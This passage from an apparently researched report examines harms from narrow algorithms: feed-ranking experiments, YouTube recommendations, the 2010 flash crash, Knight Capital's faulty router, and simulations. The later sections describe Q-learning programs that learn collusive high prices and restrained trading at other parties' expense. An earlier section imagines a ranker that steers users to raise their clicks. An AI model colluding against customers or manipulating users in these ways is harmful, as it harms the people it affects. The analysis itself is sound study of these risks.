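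It is also unclear how much of the rightward shift came from the pursuit of engagement. X's ranked feed did show more popular posts, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners, which makes it less likely that Elon Musk's preferences explain the whole difference.

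These studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Ranking clearly changes what people see. It can change how they feel while reading, and in one experiment it changed their opinions on current events. Neither experiment with a platform's own ranking found that it made people dislike the other party more. A week of much larger changes in how much hostile content people saw did have a small effect on that dislike. The remaining dispute is whether many small effects add up over years, which no experiment lasting a few months can settle.

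### How much users choose for themselves

A common accusation against YouTube was that its recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this with scripted accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the 2021 and 2022 viewing histories of 125 real people, including 93 whose news viewing was mainly far-right, a group they deliberately oversampled.

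Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The others followed recommendations, choosing either the top video in the sidebar or a random one from the sidebar or the home page.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right material. In another test, accounts switched from far-right to moderate news, and far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences mostly determine what they watch. Milli and colleagues cite other research in which viewers often reached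 extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites.

This is good evidence against an automatic slide towards extremism on YouTube after 2019, when the company substantially changed its algorithm. The earlier recommender may have behaved differently. The method also can't capture a full feedback loop, because a scripted account has no interests that a video could strengthen. It shows what YouTube recommends to a person with a given history, but not how watching those recommendations would change the person. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced some choices in the real histories, so the histories may not show what people would have chosen on their own.

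### Violence and mental health

The most serious accusation against a recommender concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Much of Myanmar's population used the internet mainly through Facebook. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred, and the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this.

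Facebook announced the ranking change described above in January 2018, several months after the mass killings began, so the change cannot have caused them, although accounts of the case sometimes blame it. An earlier version of the ranking might have contributed, since Facebook already favoured posts that it expected people to engage with. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that these algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya.

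Other causes operated at the same time. The New York Times reported in 2018 that military officers secretly ran popular pages that spread propaganda. Facebook also employed very few moderators who could read Burmese. Researchers have no similar population with a chronological Facebook feed to use as a comparison, and no reliable estimate of how many people saw the hateful posts only because the system ranked them highly. The evidence that Facebook helped spread incitement is strong, but how much its ranking algorithm contributed is unknown.

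The evidence on mental health has a similar gap. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found that their well-being improved slightly and their political polarization fell. But leaving Facebook also removes notifications, arguments and comparisons with friends, so the result does not isolate the effect of ranking. When Gauthier and colleagues changed only the ranking on X, they found no significant effect on life satisfaction. Their participants were adults with an average age of about 50, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers, whose use of these apps is the main issue in several court cases over product design.

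### Language models that rank posts

Most of these experiments tested systems that predicted reactions from past behaviour. Such a system may predict that a post will get many replies without having any information about why people are angry. Language models can now supply that information. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a language model identified support for undemocratic practices in live feeds, and the whole process added only about three seconds when a user first opened the feed.

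Platforms have begun to use technology related to language models in their rankings. The code X published in January 2026 ranks posts with a network adapted from Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI. But the network predicts likes, replies and other responses from a user's history of reactions, and the system still combines these predictions in a weighted sum. Sharing a language model's design does not by itself give a ranker the model's general knowledge.

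A ranker with a general model of the world resembles an evolutionary search that uses a language model to write candidates, because both place a capable component inside a narrow loop. The ranker's knowledge could help a company demote harmful posts, which a click predictor cannot recognize. It would also make planned manipulation more feasible. If a ranker could predict how a month of posts would change a user, and its score depended on that user's later clicks, it could search directly for changes that increase those clicks instead of relying on selection to find them by chance.

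## Trading algorithms and the flash crash

Trading programs can change the market they respond to within seconds, whereas a news feed may need months to change its users. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. No news came out that could explain the swing. Economists still disagree about the causes of this "flash crash", but most of their explanations involve simple programs that did what their owners had set them up to do.

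### Order books and fast traders

An electronic market keeps an order book, which lists people's offers to buy or sell, with the price and quantity of each. Suppose buyers have offered to take 500 contracts at 1,100.00 and another 500 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 800 at once uses up the first offer and 300 contracts of the second, so the next seller can get only 1,099.75. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, which requires plenty of waiting orders. But traders can usually cancel their waiting orders at any moment.

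High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much stock for long. They add liquidity when they leave orders waiting in the order book and remove it when they accept other people's orders.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every daytime trade from 3 to 6 May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. More than 15,000 accounts traded it. Among those that bought and sold all day while holding very little, the paper classes the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts did about a third of all trading, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Nearly 200 slower accounts with similar habits, which the paper calls market makers, did another tenth.

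### What happened on 6 May 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released the official account of the crash on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints much of the staffs' summary.

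Investors were worried that day about European government debt, especially Greece's. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and waiting orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

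High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and accumulated about 3,300, close to the most they ever held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, and over those four minutes the E-mini's price fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

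By then few long-term investors were buying. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mainly trading the same contracts back and forth with each other. Unfilled buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

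At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and more buyers came forward. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares suffered a second crisis. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and their programs could not handle. One firm stopping does little harm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no serious buyers left. The only remaining offers were placeholders at absurd prices, which market makers had posted because the rules required them to always quote a price. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest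 and Laughlin, 2016), shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and recovered to $39.51 a minute later.

The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Anyone who had sold at half price got nothing back, because a 50% drop did not meet that threshold. Many of the worst trades came from small investors, some of whom had left instructions to sell automatically if the price fell. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues judge that such crashes shake some people's confidence but probably do little to stop markets from directing money to where it is useful.

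### How selling led to more selling

The sell program used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This normally makes sense, because heavy trading usually means many buyers. On 6 May, volume soared while the waiting buy orders almost disappeared. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was partly an extremal failure, because volume stopped indicating how much selling the market could absorb under unusual conditions. It was also partly a causal failure, because the program's own sales raised the volume without bringing in any new long-term buyers. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the official findings, describes the result as a loop in which selling increased volume and higher volume sped up the selling.

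The strength of the loop depends on how often other traders resell what the program has sold. Let V₀ be the number of contracts that would change hands in a minute without the program. Suppose that traders resell each of the program's contracts k times within the minute, so that each one adds 1 + k trades to the total. Then:

next minute's volume = V₀ + 0.09(1 + k) × this minute's volume

If 0.09(1 + k) is less than 1, volume settles at V₀ ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). The middle column below shows the volume after 13 minutes, roughly the time from the start of the sale to the pause.

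| Times each contract is resold (k) | Volume after 13 minutes | Volume settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 V₀ | 1.1 V₀ |
| 5 | 2.2 V₀ | 2.2 V₀ |
| 8 | 5.0 V₀ | 5.3 V₀ |
| 10 | 13 V₀ | 100 V₀ |
| 12 | 47 V₀ | It grows without limit |

The program does almost no harm if the first buyers keep the contracts they buy. If traders resell each contract more than about 10 times, each minute's sales generate enough trading for the program to sell even more in the next minute, and volume grows without limit. With a target of 3% of volume instead of 9%, this would not happen until traders resold each contract more than 32 times.

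According to Kirilenko and colleagues, trading volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. The loop alone could have produced that increase only if k was about 8.7. The true value of k was probably lower, because many people must have been trading in response to the falling price rather than to the program.

This simplified calculation holds k constant, although traders probably resell more often when long-term buyers are scarce, and ignores that the program had only 75,000 contracts to sell. It also leaves out the price. A market can trade eight times as much as usual at a steady price if there are enough buyers, so the loop explains why the program sold so quickly but not why so few people wanted to buy.

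### Whether the sell program caused the crash

Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. In that time, long-term sellers, including the program, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The program did less than half of the selling, but it sold more than the gap of about 30,000 between sellers and buyers. If everyone else had behaved the same way without it, the two sides would have been roughly in balance.

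After buyers had returned, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, yet the price rose. This suggests that the program's selling does not fully explain the crash.

The same fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell. Comparing the two sales is the closest thing to a test of whether a less narrow method would have prevented the crash, but it is a poor test because the market was under unusual stress on 6 May.

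Nanex, a market data company, has disputed the program's role. It argues that the program never accepted existing offers to buy and only posted offers to sell, which would have put much less pressure on the price. But Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund company's own trading data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available.

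### Fast traders who did nothing unusual

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, and a survey in June 2010 found that over 80% of US retail financial advisers thought "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" had been a main cause. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the fast traders' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, over the three days before the crash and then during it. The relationship stayed almost the same for the fast traders while the price was falling, but it changed significantly for the slower market makers.

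The fast traders' normal behaviour could still make a fall worse. On the three earlier days, they made about a third of all purchases that accepted existing sell offers. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts bought before a price rise, then 15% for the first 100 at the new price. Their selling followed much the same pattern before a price fall. On a calm day, this speeds up each small price change by a few milliseconds and has little other effect. When the price is already falling steadily, it uses up the last buy orders at each level sooner. The 2014 version of the paper therefore concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

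If that is right, a trading program can help to cause a crash without malfunctioning or even changing its behaviour. A firm that sells whenever it holds more than a few hundred contracts is harmless as long as someone else wants to buy and keep the contracts. On 6 May the firms most likely to buy were following similar rules.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The data covered only completed trades, so they could not show whether fast traders had cancelled orders waiting in the book. The regulators also based part of their account on an early draft of this research, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

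### Broken links, false orders and late data

Another explanation is that markets became disconnected from one another. US shares, and funds that track them, trade in many places, and arbitrageurs normally keep the prices in line, so someone selling in one market benefits from buyers in all the others. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present what they call suggestive evidence that these links broke down, which would have left a large seller in Chicago relying on the few buyers there. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, share prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and the shares with the first mismatches were the first to crash. An earlier study, summarized in the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also found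 that the division of trading among many venues helps to explain the extreme price moves.

Mismatched prices may partly be a symptom of the crash, since prices that change very quickly are hard to keep matched. But the mismatch explanation is compatible with a large sale having started the crash, and it helps explain why the sale did so much damage.

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. He had allegedly kept large sell orders in the order book, at prices too high for anyone to accept, to give the impression that heavy selling was coming. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in November 2016, but his plea does not establish how the spoofing affected the market. Aldrich and colleagues studied the order book at millisecond intervals and found that such orders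 built up in the hour before the crash. But on the other days they sampled, orders so far from the market price had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some trading programs were designed to detect this kind of signal.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, began to arrive late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they could use the labels to identify which prices to ignore. If so, the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery than people usually think. The regulators did not think that delays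 were the main cause of the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary.

The best-supported explanation is still that a very large sale hit a market with few buyers, and ordinary fast trading made the fall steeper. Aldrich and colleagues find this consistent with the order data, and such a sale produces a similar crash in their simulation. The risk in the simulation depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to long-term investors. The contribution of market fragmentation and late data is much less clear. Nobody can rerun the day without the sell program, and outside researchers have never seen the code of the other trading programs.

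### Knight Capital's runaway router

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. Its clients' orders went through a router, a program that splits a large order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges until it has bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the fault back nine years:

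1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded to another part of the router, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched the old feature on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one.
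4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the old code had no way to tell when an order was complete, so it kept sending new ones.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight did more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

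Several checks could have prevented or limited this. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

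Knight's failure was a bug, not a case of harmful optimization. A working router steers towards a target, the number of shares the customer wants, so it is at most a weak optimizer. The faulty router had lost the information it needed to reach any target and would have kept trading whatever happened, so its losses didn't come from optimizing a badly chosen measure. The flash-crash program did what its owner had asked, but the instructions themselves were the problem. Testing the old code or having a second person check the servers would probably have helped Knight, but a better objective would not have.

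The case does show what speed can do without any optimization. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, and the final loss works out at about $10 million for each minute it ran. Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the market opened, so the delay came mainly from working out the cause. Knight's technicians tried to do this while the system was still trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then started up on those servers as well. When a system is this fast, people need a way to stop it before they understand what has gone wrong. (The SEC's Market Access Rule, which Knight broke, and the circuit breakers that pause whole markets come up under outside limits.)

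### Later crashes

Other fast electronic markets have had similar events. In 2013 share prices briefly dropped after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Programs that trade on headlines can react long before anyone has checked whether the news is true. Prices of US government bonds swung sharply on 15 October 2014, and the pound plunged on 7 October 2016.

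Cryptocurrency prices collapsed on 10 October 2025 after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Among recent crashes, this one has the clearest mechanism. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets, and cryptocurrency exchanges automatically close such a bet when its losses have used up most of the money the trader put down. Each forced sale lowers the price a little, which can trigger the next one. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures within a day. Like the 2010 loop, this one consists of simple rules that each make sense on their own, though it runs through prices instead of trading volume.

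The role of algorithms in the large market swings of 2026 is less clear. South Korea's main share index fell by 9.99% on 23 June, which triggered a 20-minute trading halt. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* attributes the fall to investors taking profits on AI and technology shares. Four weeks later the index was 26% below its peak, and US chip shares had fallen too. A flash crash reverses within minutes or hours because little has changed except the supply of buyers. The Korean fall looks more like a lasting change in what investors thought the companies were worth.

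Chinese technology shares swung even more violently in July. One index of technology companies rose by 8.4% on 9 July and by 10.7% on 21 July, with heavy losses in between. Many commentators blamed computer-driven funds. 虎嗅网's *跌停潮之后* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the wave of shares that had fallen by the daily limit, argues that these funds did not start the fall and that institutions run by human managers sold more actively. Normally, many of the funds buy what others are selling. But they use similar signals and risk limits, so when losses reach those limits, they all have to sell together. According to the article, this compressed several weeks of decline into a few days.

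That is plausible, and it resembles the behaviour of the trading firms that withdrew together in 2010. But it does not show how much smaller the swings would have been without the funds, and the funds insist that they steadied the market.

In October 2026 the head of India's National Stock Exchange, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices. Lai (2026) reports in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* that Chauhan thought traders should retrain their programs instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. Programs tuned to one set of market rules may well fail under another. But as head of the exchange, Chauhan has an interest in blaming the traders rather than the auction.

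### Warnings about AI trading

Financial authorities worry that machine learning will make sudden crashes more likely. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) expects AI to deepen liquidity in normal times but warns that many systems could sell at once under stress. Tobias Adrian, the outgoing head of the IMF's work on financial markets, repeated the warning about herd behaviour and flash crashes in July 2026, according to the German news report *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). In *AI in capital markets*, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) lists correlated models, shared data sources, self-learning trading algorithms and AI agents in high-speed markets among its main concerns.

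These are warnings about what might happen. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe more direct evidence from simulations in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, written for the European Central Bank. They put model-free Q-learning programs and large language models into the same game, in which each system acted as an investor deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. If too many investors withdraw, an otherwise sound fund can collapse, much as a bank can.

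The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy enough to survive everyone withdrawing. The language models never withdrew from a fund that healthy. This is a rare comparison of narrow optimizers and general reasoners on the same task, and the narrow optimizers did much worse.

Anand and colleagues attribute the result to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose that withdrawing always pays 1, while staying has an 80% chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of 1.6. A program starts with the correct estimate of 1.6 for staying, and after each round of staying it moves the estimate halfway towards the latest result. The estimate never quite reaches 2, so a single payoff of zero always pushes it below the 1 that withdrawing pays. The program then withdraws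 every time and never gets the good results that would correct its estimate. This has an 89% chance of happening within ten rounds.

Practical Q-learning programs adjust their estimates more gradually and sometimes try random actions, which makes the trap less severe but evidently did not remove it here. All the investors lost by withdrawing, whereas trading programs that collude learn to cooperate for a shared profit. The simulated fund is far simpler than a real market, and a company that saw its program abandon healthy funds in testing would presumably not use it.

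The language models had a different problem when the fund was neither clearly sound nor clearly doomed. Each investor's best choice then depended on what the others would do, and the models made different guesses about one another and acted unpredictably. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's health made their guesses more alike, and they began to take the same action. Such information had no effect on the Q-learning programs.

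This complicates the fear that markets will become unstable because everyone relies on the same few AI models. The language-model investors were identical and had the same instructions, yet they disagreed whenever the situation was ambiguous. The Q-learning programs all pulled out together, even though each had learned from its own payoffs.

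## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to collude

The Q-learning investors that abandoned a healthy fund all lost money by doing so. In other simulated markets, programs of the same kind learn to make more money at their customers' expense, for example by all charging high prices. These experiments are the clearest test of whether a system can do harm without a general world model, because the researchers built the learners to be model-free and can inspect everything they contain.

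### What a Q-learning program stores

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each combination of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the total profit that will follow if the program takes action a in state s and then keeps choosing the best actions it knows. After each action, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

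- π is the profit the program has just received.
- s′ is the state that came next, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for that state.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on profits one period later.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose an entry is 6.00, the program has earned 0.32, and the best entry for the next state is 6.20. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.15, the new evidence is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.21 = 6.03.

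The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries one at random. Random choices are very common at first and gradually die out.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave each program 15 prices to choose from and defined the state as the prices it and its rival had charged in the previous period. That makes 225 states and, with 15 prices for each state, a table of 3,375 numbers. The table contains no demand curve, production costs or prediction of the rival's next price. All of these affect the entries, but the program cannot separate their effects. If its costs changed, it would have to correct the entries by trial and error.

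Because its discount factor γ is above zero, the program gives weight to later profits, but it cannot predict what will produce them.

### High prices in a simulated market

Calvano and colleagues put two of these programs in a market for similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

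The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could increase its immediate profit by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one that maximizes their combined profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, whose prices settled at about 1.775 on average. The formula then gives:

| Price charged by both firms | Sales per firm | Profit per firm |
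|---|---|---|
| Competitive, 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| Learned, 1.775 | 0.416 | 0.322 |
| Monopoly, 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |

Customers paid about 20% more than under competition. The price rose only two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level, but the firms still earned about 86% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found that firms gained 85% of the extra profit in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In many experiments with human players, collusion without communication is rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four.

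The programs priced much more competitively when they had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to the future. When the weight on the future, γ, was 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the available prices could explain most of what remained.

### What keeps the prices high

A firm charging 1.775 could immediately earn more by undercutting its rival. To see why the programs did not do this, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. If the old price was 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the first cut. More than 95% of the forced cuts reduced the total profit of the program that made them.

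This looks like a cartel punishing cheats, which is how Calvano and colleagues interpret it. Economists often reserve the term "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to a price cut. They also forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival again dropped its price, to about 1.51 on average. A firm trying to deter price cuts would have little reason to lower its price when a rival raises its own. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so those programs would return there after any disturbance.

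Calvano and colleagues argued against this kind of explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to a resting point. But a price rise also leads to a dip, so the dip is not specific to cheating.

A more direct test is whether a program could earn more by cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible strategy against each trained program and found that its partner could have earned 17.5% more on average. The figure was still 10.4% for five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study. A single price cut usually lost money, but a longer plan that accounted for the rival's reactions would have increased profits. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found such a plan.

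The evidence for a true system of threats is therefore weak, but the evidence for high prices in this market is strong. Customers pay the same prices whether or not threats sustain them, so the distinction matters more to a court than to customers.

### Doubts about slow learning and special settings

One objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. In a typical setting, they took about 850,000 periods to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years, during which costs and competitors would change many times.

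Prices begin to rise well before learning is complete. A company could train its program in a simulation first, though the training may not transfer to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained against, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before pairing programs that had not trained together, and prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

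Q-learning is also unusually slow because it updates one table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs. Q-learning's slowness is a good reason to doubt that simple Q-learning programs are colluding in shops today, but it is only weak evidence against collusion by other algorithms.

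Results also depend on the number of possible prices and the length of training. More possible prices mean more entries to learn, so the same amount of experimenting tests each one less often. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limited training to 2 million steps and found prices only 24% of the way to the monopoly level, equivalent to a profit gain of about 37%.

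A third doubt is whether some of these results show collusion or a failure to explore. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied learners that cared only about immediate profit. Prices fell to the competitive level when the learners could also update their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profit each would have earned. This suggests that prices had been high because the learners had not tested the alternatives. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that those learners explored mechanically, and that learners that explore at random acquire genuinely collusive strategies. But *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs with no memory can also settle on high prices, although they cannot respond to a rival's price cut.

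High prices that result from failed exploration may not last as long as those sustained by a real threat of retaliation. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly discard programs that missed large profits. That is plausible if someone at the firm can tell what the program is missing, but this is hard to see from sales records when the program never tries the better strategy.

### Trading programs that hold back

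Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended this research to financial markets. In their simulation, Q-learning programs act as speculators who know an asset's true value. They trade with three other groups:

- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is low compared with the asset's usual value and sell when it is high, whatever the latest news.
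- A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders.

When an asset is worth more than usual, speculators make money by buying it, but their buying pushes the price towards the true value and shrinks the profit on each unit. Suppose there are two speculators and the price responds to their orders at a fixed rate. Each buys a third of the amount that would close the gap between price and value if they compete, or a quarter if they form a perfect cartel. If competition earns them 100 each, the cartel earns them 112.5 each. But if only one buys the smaller amount, the other can earn about 127, leaving the first with 84.

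The programs learned to trade less aggressively without any agreement, communication or intent. In the main low-noise experiment, their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, which was about 75% of the extra profit a cartel would have made. Across the simulations, when the programs colluded more, prices reflected news less accurately and other traders' orders moved prices more.

#### Learned threats

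When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the programs develop something like a threat. The market is then inefficient, in the sense that the market maker mainly tries to avoid holding unwanted stock instead of setting an accurate price. The price also shows fairly clearly how aggressively the speculators traded. Dou and colleagues explain the learning process as follows:

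1. While the programs act mostly at random, large trades earn the most, so all the programs start to favour them.
2. Once they all trade heavily, profits are poor and the table entries for large trades fall.
3. Occasional experiments reveal that small trades do better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Small trades also keep the next price move moderate, so this state keeps recurring and the entries for small trades rise.
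4. After a large price move, large trades still have the highest entries, so all the programs trade heavily for a period or two.

The last step works like a punishment, although the programs store nothing about rivals or cheating. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' state, the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the programs sustain the collusion by responding to past prices. Still, Dou and colleagues tested only whether small changes in strategy would be profitable, so a larger change might be, as it was in the pricing market.

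#### "Artificial stupidity"

When noise is high or information-insensitive investors are scarce, the last price is a poor indicator of what the speculators did. The programs then do not learn threats, but they still earn more than they would under competition because they share a bias in how they learn.

This bias is the hot stove effect, which also misled the fund investors. If noise traders happen to buy just as a program buys heavily, the price jumps and the program loses a lot. It rarely tries that trade again, so its entry for that trade stays too low. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and the entry becomes too high, but the program keeps repeating the trade and later results bring the entry back down. The bias is strongest for large trades because noise affects their profits most.

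Unlike the fund investors, the speculators gain from their shared caution. Each could earn more by trading more heavily, but together they profit because their restraint keeps prices further from true values. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

They confirmed that no threat was involved by forcing one program to trade more heavily for one period. That program gained at the other's expense, and the other did not react. Changing how much the programs valued future profits also made little difference, whereas threats work only on a program that values them.

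In the main high-noise experiment, each of the two speculators earned about 54 per period. Information-insensitive investors as a group lost about 88 per period, and noise traders lost about 20.

This mechanism is especially relevant to narrow optimizers because the harm comes from the learners' errors. A program that correctly estimated the value of large trades would compete harder, giving other traders better prices. The learners' lack of foresight is part of what causes the harm, though such a lack is usually a reason to think a system less dangerous.

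Somewhat less crude learners might also have the bias, since Dou and colleagues describe it as a general feature of reinforcement learning that persists in sophisticated settings. They also warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity could stop them from learning threats but make the bias worse.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argue that firms would not replace a biased program with a better one, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's extra profit would disappear. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because it requires each firm to give up an immediate advantage for the sake of the group, and trading firms have spent heavily on being slightly faster than one another.

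All of this evidence comes from simulations, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At a thousand trades a second, that would be about six hours to 19 months of continuous trading. Firms often train trading programs in simulated markets, so a program could do this learning before it trades with real money. But no one has shown that real trading programs collude in either way.

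### German petrol stations

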